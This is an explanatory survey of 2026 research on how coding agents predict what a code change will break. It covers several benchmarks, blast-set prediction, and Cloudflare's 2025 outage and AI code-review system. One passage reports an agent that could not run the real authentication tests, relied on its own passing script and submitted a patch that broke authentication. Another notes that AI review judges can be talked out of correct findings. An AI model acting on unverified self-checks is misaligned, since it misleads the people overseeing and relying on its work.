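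GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both had a median precision, recall and F1 of zero, so each failed to identify any impacted entity correctly on at least half of the commits. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.22 or more on its best quarter of the commits, while GPT-5-mini had an F1 of zero on at least three quarters of them.

The test was unusually hard, though. An answer counted only if it matched the entity's full name exactly, including its package, class and input types, as in `org.test.Class1.foo(int)`. A model that found the right method but got one input type wrong received no credit, and the answer also counted as a false alarm. The models could reach the code only through a web search tool, so they couldn't search a whole project for every use of a name.

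The models also weren't shown how the seed code had changed. In the counter example, a model would learn that `loadCounter` had changed, but not that it had become an `AtomicInteger`. When the researchers added the changed lines, the medians stayed at zero, but GPT-5's upper-quartile F1 rose to 0.40. GPT-5-mini's rose only to 0.04, perhaps because it opened no project folders for 22 of the 40 commits. These results are weak evidence of how well a coding agent would do with its own copy of the project, which it can search and compile.

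### katIA: a graph and a model together

*Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026), from the same group, combines static analysis with a language model. Its system, katIA, first lists everything directly connected to the seed changes using static analysis, which reads the code without running it. The language model then receives this list, the seed changes and the bug report, removes entities that probably don't need to change, and adds any that seem to be missing.

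One version does all of this in a single prompt. The other uses three agents. The first agent collects evidence for and against each entity, the second edits the list, and the third puts it into the required format.

To test katIA, the researchers labelled 1,931 changed entities in 263 bug-fixing commits from 22 projects. They classed 498 as seeds, 1,327 as impacted and 106 as unrelated to the fix. The table gives scores for matching only the class and entity name, and the F1 for matching the full name.

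| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 by full name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis alone | 16.9% | 24.9% | 15.6% | 14.6% |
| One prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.1% | 22.9% | 18.5% | 15.8% |
| One prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9% | 26.7% | 27.0% | 22.4% |
| One prompt, Qwen3 Coder Plus | 36.4% | 32.3% | 28.5% | 25.2% |
| Three agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 38.0% | 33.3% | 29.1% |
| RIPPLE, GPT-4o | 28.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% | – |

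With a single prompt, the models mostly helped by removing wrong entries. The three agents also found more of the impacted entities. They took a median of 11 seconds and cost a median of 0.6 cents per commit. The researchers didn't test whether this improvement came from dividing the work, using different prompts or making more model calls.

katIA's lead over RIPPLE is approximate because RIPPLE's score comes from its own paper, which used 100 commits and considered only methods. RIPPLE also started from a single seed, which its developers chose by counting dependencies. katIA received every seed the human labellers identified, almost two per commit, and some of its advantage may come from this extra information.

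Repeating a prompt could also change the list. Over three attempts, Gemini gave identical answers for 262 of the 263 commits, Qwen3 Coder Plus for 110, and GPT-5.4 Mini for 57.

### What such a list is worth

When entities were matched by full name, the three-agent version of katIA had a precision of 32.9% and a recall of 33.8%. At about these rates, if a change affected six entities, katIA would list six, two of them correct. A developer who relied on the list would check four entities unnecessarily and miss four that needed changing. A judge agent could start from the list, but if it checked nothing else, it would miss about two-thirds of the impacted code.

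No tool could be expected to score close to 100% on this test, because the human labels are uncertain. Three researchers separately labelled the same 100 commits before discussing them. On average, two researchers agreed on 51% of the entities that either of them labelled as impacted. Grading one researcher's labels against another's would therefore give an F1 of about 68%, even though the researchers had the easier task of sorting entities they already knew had changed.

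A commit also records only what developers changed, which may not be everything the change affected. Suppose the billing program from the customer migration example were in the same codebase as the migration script, and the developers forgot about it. The commit wouldn't include it, so a tool that correctly warned about it would lose precision. A tool would also lose precision for listing a method whose behaviour changed but whose code didn't need to. Some of the "wrong" entries on katIA's lists may therefore be useful warnings.

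Tavakoli and Alimadadi avoided part of this problem by having two people decide which functions a change might affect, whether or not anyone had edited them. By their judgment, 65% of the top five recommendations from recordings were relevant, compared with 51% of the top five from commit history. These figures aren't directly comparable with katIA's, because the programs were in another language and precision in the first five entries doesn't show how much a tool missed. The history search also had access to commits made after the change, which a developer making the change would not have had.

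In another respect, the katIA test was too easy. The researchers left out 117 of the 400 commits they examined because these lacked either a seed or an impacted entity. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the tool would raise a false alarm about a change that affects nothing else.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 Coder Plus date from 2025, and GPT-5.4 Mini is newer but small. None of them could open the source code. Stengg and colleagues plan to add this access, and a study of written requirements suggests it could make a large difference. In *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis*, Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) gave a model a complete list of requirements and a proposed change to one part of the system. On an industrial data set, the model found 85.7% of the affected requirements, and an engineer had to review only 3% of the list. The result may not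 carry over to code, because requirements are shorter and describe their purpose in plain language.

### Giving an agent the dependencies

If a project records its dependencies precisely enough, a program can calculate what a change will affect instead of having a model predict it. *From Ripple to Boundary* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for payment software at Tencent, where language models generate code from design diagrams. The system gives each part of a design a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the fingerprints of the parts it uses. Adding a field to a request therefore changes the fingerprints of the request, the interface that uses it, and every diagram that includes the interface. The agent then receives only the affected diagrams and their code.

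In early tests, the system traced every change that the researchers introduced, and an agent updated more than ten real diagrams without unintended edits. The resulting boundary, which Bai and colleagues call exact, is exact only for the links in the design. The system can't follow a dependency that exists in the running software but appears in no diagram. The researchers haven't yet measured how often this happens.

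Ordinary coding agents find dependencies mainly by searching for words. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added comments to a project's code that listed which functions call each function and which classes build on each class. With these comments, the share of tasks in which the first five guesses by OpenAI's Codex agent included every function it needed to fix rose by 2.2 percentage points. Its results also varied about half as much between runs. They used comments because agents in a 20-task pilot had mostly ignored an optional tool that provided the same kind of information.

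### TDAD: a map from code to tests

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gave agents a different kind of map that lists the tests most likely to be relevant to each source file. The system builds the map from calls, imports, class relationships and naming conventions, such as testing `foo.py` in `test_foo.py`. The agent receives the map as a text file with 20 lines of instructions. After fixing the bug, it looks up the files it changed, runs the listed tests and repairs anything that fails.

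The main experiment tested a compressed version of the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, small enough for a home computer, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One group of runs had ordinary instructions, a second had instructions to write tests before code (test-driven development), and a third had test-first instructions and the map.

| | Ordinary instructions | Test-first instructions | Test-first instructions and map |
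|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Tasks with a submitted patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Previously passing tests that broke | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30% | 33% | 33% |

Alonso and colleagues emphasise the third row, where the share of broken tests fell by 70% with the map and rose with test-first instructions alone. They suggest the long test-first instructions took up space the small model needed for the code, and that the agent attempted larger fixes without knowing what they might break. But the share of patches that broke something did not fall with the map.

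Two tasks account for almost all of the map's apparent benefit. In one, the agent with ordinary instructions broke all 322 tests, while the agent with the map broke 12. In the other, the agent with ordinary instructions broke all 80 tests, while the agent with the map broke none because it submitted nothing. Without these two tasks, the rates are 1.8% with ordinary instructions and 1.7% with the map. Most of the harm from test-first instructions also comes from a few tasks, with three accounting for 603 of the 799 broken tests. In two of those three, the agent with ordinary instructions hadn't submitted a patch.

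A patch that breaks every test has probably damaged something basic, so running almost any of those tests would reveal the problem. The map may therefore have helped mainly by getting the agent to run some existing tests, rather than by picking the right ones. Comparing the agent with one that runs randomly chosen tests could settle this.

Alonso and colleagues also suggest that the agent with the map submitted fewer patches because it recognised the risk. But the agent with test-first instructions and no map submitted almost as few, so the instructions seem a more likely cause.

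A second experiment used another small model on 25 tasks. With the map, it submitted 17 patches instead of 10 and resolved eight issues instead of six. Neither version broke any tests, so this experiment can't show whether the map prevents regressions. The two experiments also don't show how much a current frontier model would gain. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, warn that overall improvements in this field can hide results that differ by model, task and way of counting, and TDAD's two regression measures are a clear example.

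### Predicting impact and choosing tests

Choosing which tests to run is easier than predicting which code a change will affect. A test passes or fails when it runs, and running an unnecessary one wastes some computing time. A developer or an agent still has to review a list of affected code to decide whether anything on it is wrong, so unnecessary entries waste their attention.

Researchers call a selection of tests for a code change *safe* if it contains every test whose result the change could affect. *Synapse* (2026), a system that repairs the written instructions agents follow, first identifies which instructions an edit might affect, then looks for tests that use them.

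Choosing the right tests to run can save a lot of time. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes an agent that makes programs faster. After each round of edits, a controller uses records of which code each test runs to run only the tests that the changes could affect. This reduced the number of tests run by 66% to 99% on one benchmark and by 47% to 98% on another. The final patches were also correct more often than when the agent chose its own tests.

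Even a safe test selection can't find more than the full test suite would. If a change alters the order of a method's results and no test checks the order, every selected test will pass. An impact prediction could still point to the code that relied on the old order, and an agent could then write the missing test. Predictions are most useful where the existing tests are weak, although low recall means they will miss many of these places too.

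The right tests also have to run. *ANTE* (2026) describes an agent whose patch to the web framework Django passed all the tests for the requested fix but broke authentication for projects with custom user models. The agent had tried to run the authentication tests, but the first run failed because of a missing module and the next because of the test settings. It then relied on its own script, which passed, and submitted the patch. Fourteen other attempts in the same experiment ended the same way.

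## When the affected component lies outside the repository

The authentication tests that the Django agent couldn't get to run were in the project it was editing. But companies often divide their software among many repositories, separate collections of code that different teams maintain. An agent usually works in one repository and runs only that repository's tests. Those tests can still pass when a change breaks a program in another repository, and tools that predict impact inside a single codebase don't analyze other repositories.

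### Tasks that span several repositories

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 120 real bug fixes and new features that each required changes in two or three repositories. For each task, the agent received one request and a workspace containing the repositories that needed changes and up to 20 others, and had to work out which to edit. It solved the task only if every repository that needed changes passed hidden tests. The table shows how often each setup succeeded and divides its failures into three kinds.

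| Model and agent software | Tasks solved | Failures: missed part of the scope | Failures: saw the work but didn't do it | Failures: edited every repository, still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Codex | 42.5% | 37.7% | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 37.5% | 21.3% | 5.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 35.0% | 25.6% | 6.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Code | 32.5% | 30.9% | 1.2% | 67.9% |
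| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 26.7% | 30.7% | 8.0% | 61.4% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 20.0% | 30.2% | 9.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 10.8% | 37.4% | 52.3% | 10.3% |

The best setup completed at least one repository in 83% of tasks but every repository in only 42.5%. In 26 tasks, it missed part of the required scope. One task was to add the same new policy to the Go, Python and Ruby toolkits of Sentry, a company whose software reports errors in other programs. The agent declared that the target was the Go toolkit, read the Python code for reference, and changed only Go. All 14 hidden tests for Go passed, and all 35 for the other two toolkits failed.

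Qwen missed part of the scope in only 16 tasks, so the setup that solved the most tasks wasn't the best at finding what a change affects.

These counts probably understate how often agents overlook affected code. The researchers put a failure in the last column if the agent had made a substantive change in every repository, even if it had missed another affected place in one of them. In one such run, the agent corrected how Sentry's Python toolkit attaches tracing data to web requests but missed the code for background jobs, which still overwrote the data. The search was also fairly small, since the median workspace had only three repositories besides those that needed changes, while a large company may have thousands.

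### When both programs share the mistake

Another Sentry task involved Symbolicator, a service that makes crash reports readable. A program sends Symbolicator a request that describes an error, and the agent was asked to include the error's type and, optionally, the module it came from as separate labelled fields. The agent instead made the program send the error's name as a single piece of text, and changed Symbolicator to match.

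The agent's 18 local tests of Symbolicator passed. One new test supplied the name as plain text, and a helper left the new field at its default value, so neither covered the structured form. When the hidden tests sent properly structured requests, Symbolicator rejected them because it expected text, and it passed only one of six tests. The other two repositories in the task passed all their hidden tests.

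A judge that reran the agent's tests or compared the two programs would have approved this work, because the tests passed and the programs agreed with each other. Only a test based on the required format would have exposed the mistake.

Seeing several repositories at once can still help an agent. Wang and colleagues tested the best setup on 89 of the tasks, both with all the repositories together and with a separate run for each repository that needed changes. The joint runs solved 36 tasks and the separate runs 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one task that only the joint run solved, the agent compared two implementations of the same behaviour and corrected a difference between them.

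Separate runs helped mainly with repositories that a failed joint run had left untouched. They fixed 12 of these 20, but only five of the 53 that the joint run had already edited. Somebody had to choose the repository for each separate run, so these results don't show that an agent could have found the missed repositories by itself.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CrossSWE*, tested newer models on 171 tasks and confirmed that each task required changes in more than one place. For a task with two repositories, they ran the tests on all four combinations of old and corrected code, and kept the task only if the tests passed with both corrections and failed with the other three combinations. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.5% of the tasks. Inconsistency between repositories, such as incompatible interfaces, was the most common cause of its failures and accounted for 44.2% of them.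 For the three other models with published figures, this cause accounted for 29.2% to 41.2% of failures.

The agents received only the relevant repositories, so they failed even though they didn't have to search for the right ones. When the researchers asked for only one repository's part of a two-repository task, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose to 64.6%. They conclude that coordinating changes adds difficulty, but two changes are harder to get right than one even when they don't need to be coordinated.

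### Blast sets, hidden couplings and silent breaks

In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before anyone runs the components, which ones a change will break. They call these components the change's *blast set*. A *consumer* is a component that depends on the part being changed.

The usual method, *reachability*, follows the dependency graph backwards from the change and marks every consumer along the way. It wrongly marks consumers that can tolerate the change, and it misses those connected only through a hidden coupling, like the one behind a major outage at the internet company Cloudflare in 2025.

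A *silent break* is a failure in another component that the edited repository's tests don't reveal. It can happen even when the graph shows the link, because the agent may not run the other component's tests.

Su and colleagues generated small artificial systems with four to seven services, a shared library and usually a database. Because they built the systems, they knew every real dependency and could hide some from the predictor. To imitate what real mapping tools miss, they hid 60% of the links through which a service reads a database, 35% of calls between services, and 5% of imports. In the test systems, 34.8% of the broken consumers could be reached only through a hidden link. That figure depends on the hiding rates they chose, so it isn't an estimate for real companies.

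### The unavoidable error

Suppose many companies have the same recorded dependency graph, and each makes the same customer migration. In 30% of them, a billing program still reads the old table through a link that the graph doesn't show.

A predictor that sees only the graph and the change gets the same input from every company, so it has to give them all the same answer. If it says that the billing program is safe, it is wrong for 30% of the companies. If it says that the program will break, it is wrong for 70%. It can instead give a probability *p*, which makes its average squared error

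0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*²

This is smallest at *p* = 0.3, where it equals 0.21. No amount of skill can reduce it further, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two kinds of company.

Su and colleagues state the general result as Remark 1. For any predictor that uses only the recorded graph and the change,

expected squared error ≥ expected value of Σ *q*(1 − *q*)

For each component, *q* is the share of systems with that graph and that change in which the component breaks, and the sum covers all components. The minimum is zero only if every system with the same graph responds to the change the same way.

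Adding the missing links doesn't necessarily bring the minimum to zero. For example, two programs may call a service whose reply includes a customer's phone number, even though only one of them uses the number. If a change renames the phone number field, only that program breaks, but the graph shows the same link for both.

The argument also applies to a judge agent that reads the same graph as the worker. Neither a more capable judge nor a vote among judges from different companies can get below the minimum, because they all lack the same information.

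The argument no longer applies once the judge can run the affected programs, because the billing program will fail in one kind of company and work in the other. Reading the billing program's code could also settle the question. But the judge first has to know that the program exists and have access to it. With a trial run of the whole system, the judge doesn't need to identify the right program, as long as the trial includes it.

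Watching a system while it runs can reveal some of the missing links. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes a tool that reconstructed 32 links among 20 services from three minutes of network activity, without reading their configuration. Its developers built the test system themselves and sent it steady traffic, and they have no evidence of how well the tool finds rarely used links. In three minutes, it would probably miss a billing program that runs once a month.

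Such a map also goes out of date. *Complexity at Scale* (2025) found that how services at the Chinese company Alibaba interact over time can differ from a static map of their dependencies. It also warns that the dependencies themselves change.

### Learning from changes that broke something

Su and colleagues' alternative to reachability is a language model trained on what happened when changes were run. It has three stages:

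1. *Explore.* The researchers restore a system to the same starting state several times, apply a different change each time, and record what breaks. They can concentrate on components for which the graph has been wrong before.
2. *Learn.* They train a language model on these records to predict the blast set from a description of the change, the nearby part of the graph and the results of any earlier checks.
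3. *Act.* They have the model make many predictions about a proposed change. If a consumer appears in 30% of the predicted blast sets, its estimated probability of breaking is 30%.

On 90 changes to artificial systems not used in training, the trained model averaged an F1 of 0.571, compared with 0.431 for reachability. The model also scored higher on breaks where links were hidden (0.304 compared with 0.189), but reachability did better on breaks that followed recorded links.

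A model that reads the graph can find some hidden couplings because every link the researchers hid left a weaker trace there. For example, a hidden call to another service left a configuration entry with that service's address. The model could learn which traces usually indicate a real dependency. This doesn't contradict Remark 1, because the traces are part of the graph and using them only brings the model closer to the minimum error. In a real system, a hidden coupling may leave no trace.

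Even with these traces, the model was unreliable where the graph showed no path. Across nine trained versions, 85% of missed breaks and 96% of false alarms involved consumers that reachability hadn't marked. A much simpler statistical model, which used the type of change and counts of links, had the highest overall F1 in the comparison. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning from recorded outcomes, whatever the type of model.

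The researchers also tested real libraries, using the test suites of dependent packages to see what broke. On 137 breaking changes that the graph had missed, reachability had an F1 of 0.137. The trained model scored 0.142, which rose to a still poor 0.198 when it was also given information on how each consumer used the changed code. On breaks that the graph did capture, reachability outscored the trained model, 0.675 to 0.575.

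In a separate experiment, a trained model acted as the agent. It listed the consumers at risk from a change, then chose which ones to update before releasing the change.

| | Artificial systems, untrained | Artificial systems, trained | Real libraries, untrained | Real libraries, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected consumers found | 44% | 59% | 28% | 50% |
| Services left broken per task | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
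| Overall score | 0.721 | 0.773 | 0.453 | 0.613 |

The overall score starts at 1 and loses 0.25 for each service left broken, 0.05 for each consumer updated in advance, and 0.05 for releasing the change. On real libraries, the trained agent found more of the affected consumers, but fewer broken services account for only about 0.02 of its 0.16 gain. The rest must come from updating fewer unaffected consumers, since it made about five updates per task instead of eight.

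The agents in this experiment had 3 billion parameters, and the model with the F1 of 0.571 had half a billion. Both are far smaller than the leading coding models. Most of the evidence comes from artificial systems that resemble the training data, and Su and colleagues didn't compare their training with ordinary fine-tuning on code. One of them, Hasibul Haque, heads a company that sells models for overseeing AI agents, according to DRJ's *AI Coding Agents Are Blind*, and another, Liang Zhao, helps guide its research.

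A larger model might predict breaks better without this training, but *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* gives some reason to doubt it. The paper tested how well models predict what happens when code runs, including test results, running time and memory use. Even the leading models performed only modestly.

### When to pay for a check

A break probability helps an agent decide whether to run a consumer, update it in advance or leave it alone. Suppose that checking a consumer costs 0.2, repairing it in advance costs 1, and leaving it broken costs 10. If the consumer has a 30% chance of breaking, the expected costs are:

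| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0.3 × 10 | 3.0 |
| Repair it without checking | 1 | 1.0 |
| Check it, and repair it only if it would break | 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 | 0.5 |

The agent should check. In general, for a break probability β, Su and colleagues' rule is to check when

check cost + β × repair cost < the smaller of repair cost and β × damage cost

With these costs, the agent should check the consumer when β is between about 2% and 80%. Below that range, it should leave the consumer unchanged, and above it, it should repair the consumer without checking.

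Reachability gives only yes-or-no answers, which amount to probabilities of 1 and 0. An agent following the rule never checks at either value, because it already treats the answer as certain. The rule also can't protect a consumer the agent doesn't know about, because the agent has no probability to enter for that consumer.

The calculation assumes that a check always reveals a break, but often the only available check is the consumer's existing test suite, which may miss the break. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, reports that existing Java tests caught 47% of the faults researchers planted in direct dependencies and 35% of those planted in indirect ones.

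Suppose the check in the example catches 47% of breaks and raises no false alarms. If the tests pass, the chance that the consumer will break falls from 30% to about 19%:

0.3 × 0.53 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.53) ≈ 0.19

Leaving the consumer alone would then cost 1.9 on average, so the agent should repair it anyway. Since it would repair the consumer whether the tests passed or failed, the check wastes 0.2. At these costs, a check has to catch more than about 81% of breaks to be worth running.

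Predictions may be unnecessary when checks are reliable and take few resources. In Su and colleagues' artificial systems, an agent that relied on the trained model's probabilities scored 0.757. Checking every consumer scored 0.780 with a penalty of 0.02 per check, and 0.826 with a penalty of 0.01. A trial run of the whole system before every change scored 0.823. The probabilities were most useful for deciding when to do a trial run. An agent that used them this way also scored 0.823, but incurred only a fifth of the total penalty for trials.

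### How often dependents really break

Far fewer programs break after a change than a dependency graph might suggest. One study in the review found that changes to shared code in Pharo, a programming environment, could have affected 61% of the projects that depended on it, but only 5% reacted by changing their own code. A tool that warned every project at risk would have sent about 12 warnings for each project that reacted. The share that broke may be higher than 5%, because some projects may have broken without anyone fixing them. In Maven, the main collection of Java packages, breaking changes affected 7.9% of the packages' users.

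A change to a library may not affect the programs that depend on it. Other libraries never use 87% of the public methods in Maven packages. Developers also avoid updates, and in one study they ignored 69% of new releases. When they did update, 4.4% of updates to the next version broke the program, compared with 11.6% of updates straight to the latest version.

The low rates may not apply to services within a company. A developer who uses a library can stay on the old version, but if one team removes a database table, every program that reads the table loses access immediately.

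Many breaks also come through indirect dependencies, the packages that a program's own dependencies rely on. They account for 57.8% of the breaks in a study of npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, but only about 20% in a study of Maven. The review describes them as the source of most breaks in both, which the Maven figure doesn't support. The Maven study found that 61% of programs directly used code from packages they hadn't declared as dependencies, so a map built only from declared dependencies would miss those links.

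Some breaks produce no error. In one example from the review, the machine-learning library scikit-learn changed a default setting, and the accuracy of an unchanged program rose from 5% to 82%. A change that made the results worse could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

Agents still struggle to repair programs after a dependency changes. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents 203 real upgrades that required changes to a project's own code. The best setup, GPT-5.5 with GitHub's Copilot software, completed 49.3%. Agents often updated some of the affected files but missed others. Telling agents to read the migration guide, search the whole repository and test the result raised the number of completed upgrades by 15%. Luo and colleagues also mention an automated upgrade at Spotify in 2026 that passed the company's safety checks but failed after release.

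*DepRepair* (2026) gives the model more help by supplying the relevant changes in the dependency and the places where the project uses them. With this information, GPT-5.5 repaired 89.5% of 95 broken upgrades. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what the extra information adds, but it suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding out what changed and where it matters.

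## Cloudflare's 2025 outage and its AI code reviewers

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025, a change to one of its databases crashed software that the change hadn't touched, and much of the network stopped serving pages. By the following spring, AI agents were reviewing code in more than 5,000 of the company's repositories. Cloudflare's detailed descriptions of the outage and the review system make it possible to compare what went wrong with what the agents can check.

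### From database permissions to error pages

Cloudflare (2025) published a post-mortem the same day. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a cluster of ClickHouse databases. The cluster spreads its data over many machines, and users query combined tables in a database called `default`, which draw on underlying tables in a database called `r0`. Users already had access to the underlying tables, but when they asked ClickHouse which columns existed, it listed only those in `default`. The change made this access explicit so that the cluster could apply limits to each user separately. The list then included the columns in `r0` too.

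One program that depended on the old list built a file every five minutes for Bot Management, a product that uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a program. The file lists the model's input features. To get them, the program queried the columns of any table called `http_requests_features`, without naming a database. After the change, it received columns from both databases and wrote the duplicates into the file.

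Every machine in the network runs a program called the core proxy, which reads this file. The proxy reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the model normally used about 60. When a file with more than 200 features arrived, the newer version of the proxy crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked human visitors.

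Errors had reached customers' websites by 11:28. Because engineers were updating the cluster gradually, the program sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, so the network kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare's status page happened to go down, and the team at first suspected an attack. At 14:24 the team stopped the bad files, and by 14:30 it had restored most traffic by using an earlier file. The last services recovered at 17:06. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, thousands of sites went fully or partly offline, including ChatGPT, Claude, Spotify, X and Zoom.

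Cloudflare called this its worst outage since 2019. It did not attribute the change to AI.

### What a reviewer would have needed to see

The permissions change worked as intended, so tests of the permissions would have passed. The diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes, would not have included the program that built the file. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have needed to know which programs query the database for its columns and how they use the results. A dependency graph might have shown that this program queried the cluster, but it probably wouldn't have shown the hidden coupling, which was that the program needed each column to appear only once.

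The query had worked while only one of the two databases was visible to the program. A careful reviewer could have asked the author to name the database in the query, but no ordinary test would have failed until the permissions changed. The most useful check would have been to run the program on an updated part of the cluster and compare the new file with the old one.

Reasoning about the file's size could have misled a reviewer, because doubling 60 features gives 120, well within the limit of 200. Cloudflare writes that the number of rows more than doubled, but it must have more than tripled to pass the limit, and the post-mortem doesn't explain the difference. A reviewer who didn't run the program to get the real number could therefore have found the faulty query, looked up the limit in the proxy's code, and still concluded that the change was safe.

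The crash was easier to foresee from the code. The newer proxy, written in Rust, called `unwrap()`, a function that crashes the program if the operation before it returned an error. A reviewer could have noticed this call without knowing anything about the databases, and a test with 201 features would have triggered the crash. But the reviewer would have had to see it as a real possibility that Cloudflare's own software would produce a file more than three times its usual size.

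A program generated the bad file and the network distributed it automatically, so no reviewer looked at it first. Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), explains that new software goes first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, and that the system can reverse a release if something goes wrong. Configuration files skipped these stages. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it now releases most configuration changes gradually too, and that the proxy keeps its old file if it can't read a new one. Both measures limit the damage even if everyone has missed the cause.

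### Seven specialists and a coordinator

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the AI reviewers, which are also part of the repair plan. Engineers first gave a model a diff and asked it to find bugs. The output included vague suggestions, nonexistent syntax errors, and advice to add error handling that was already there.

The current system sends each merge request (a proposed change to shared code) to up to seven specialist agents. They check security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, compliance with company rules, and whether the project's instructions for AI agents are up to date. The specialists can search the repository, and they label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion.

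Their prompts also list what to ignore. The security reviewer's prompt, for example, excludes theoretical risks that require unlikely conditions, and problems in unchanged code that the merge request doesn't affect. Cloudflare credits these lists with much of the reduction in noise. But a reviewer might have classed an oversized feature file as an unlikely condition, and it can apply the rule about unchanged code correctly only if it can identify what the change affects.

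A coordinator agent then merges duplicate findings and drops those that seem speculative, trivial or false, reading the source code when it is unsure. It also decides whether to approve the merge request. Cloudflare deliberately biased this decision towards approval, so a request with a single warning still passes. Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk make the coordinator withdraw its approval, and any critical finding blocks the merge. A human reviewer can force approval by writing "break glass" in a comment.

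The depth of a review depends mainly on the size of the change. The table covers the 30 days to 9 April 2026, and its agent counts include the coordinator.

| Level | Changes covered | Agents | Reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines in at most 20 files | 2 | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines in at most 20 files | 4 | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Larger changes, and any that touch security-sensitive files | 7 or more | 78,611 | $1.68 |

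The size of a code change is only a rough guide to its danger. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service. Cloudflare's system would give such a change a full review if the file's path suggested a connection to security. Otherwise, one general reviewer and the coordinator would check it.

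In those 30 days the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took three minutes and 39 seconds. The reviews cost an average of $1.19 each, or about $156,000 in total.

### What the override rate measures

The reviewers produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. Cloudflare describes their accuracy as impressive but publishes no figure for it. It states that the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but in its own table the code quality reviewer's share was 8.6% (6,460 of 74,898). The code quality reviewer may find more serious faults or may label faults more harshly, and only an independent check of the findings could settle which.

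Cloudflare is proudest of the override rate. Engineers used "break glass" 288 times, or in 0.6% of merge requests. But most merge requests were presumably approved and needed no override. It would be better to divide by the number of blocked merge requests, which Cloudflare doesn't give. If the system had blocked 3,000, for example, engineers would have overridden nearly 10% of them.

Developers also have an easier way to dismiss a finding. If they reply "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the system treats the finding as resolved. If they disagree, the coordinator reads their reasons and either accepts them or argues back. The coordinator could therefore drop a correct finding, as the judges did when Brown and colleagues showed them a false expert note. A low override rate could reflect accurate reviews, lenient reviews, or developers who dismiss findings one at a time. It also doesn't measure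 how many harmful changes the system approved, because developers don't override approvals they wanted.

### Which faults the reviewers could have stopped

Cloudflare links the outage to its AI reviewers through the Codex, a set of engineering rules that the reviewers enforce. One rule forbids `unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. Cloudflare argues that if such rules had been in force earlier, the November outage and another on 5 December "would have been rejected merge requests instead of global incidents".

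This is plausible for the November crash. The forbidden call was visible in the code, and finding it doesn't require a language model. Reimann, in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, describes ordinary code-checking programs that enforce mechanical rules in milliseconds, with one for Rust in development. But Cloudflare wrote the rule with the outage in mind, and rejecting the `unwrap()` would not have removed the duplicate features from the file. The result would have depended on what the programmer wrote instead. Some customers on the older proxy, which didn't crash, still blocked real visitors.

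The December outage fits the claim less well. It affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) blames a simple coding error that had gone undetected for many years. The reviewers could have caught the error only if they had been running when somebody wrote the code, or if somebody had later edited it and prompted a review.

By August 2026, the AI code reviewer had flagged almost 230,000 departures from the Codex and withheld approval over nearly 16,000 of them, about 7%. A departure can block a merge only if the rule it breaks is mandatory and Cloudflare has moved that rule from "approved" to "enforced". These counts show that the rules affect daily work, but not how many of the rejected changes would have caused harm.

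Cloudflare says the reviewers often don't know why engineers designed a system in a certain way, or whether a change moves the design in the right direction, and that they struggle with subtle concurrency faults, which appear only when several operations happen in a particular order. It also says they can't confirm that a change is safe for other systems. For example, a reviewer can flag an interface change that might break three programs, but can't verify that somebody has updated all three. The permissions change in November was this kind of problem, and no rule about `unwrap()` would have exposed it.

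An outage on 20 February 2026 had a similar cause. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that a new cleanup program requested from a server the blocks of internet addresses that customers wanted to remove, but sent the label `pending_delete` without a value. The server ignored the empty label and returned every customer's blocks, which the program began deleting. About 1,100 blocks went offline before an engineer stopped the program.

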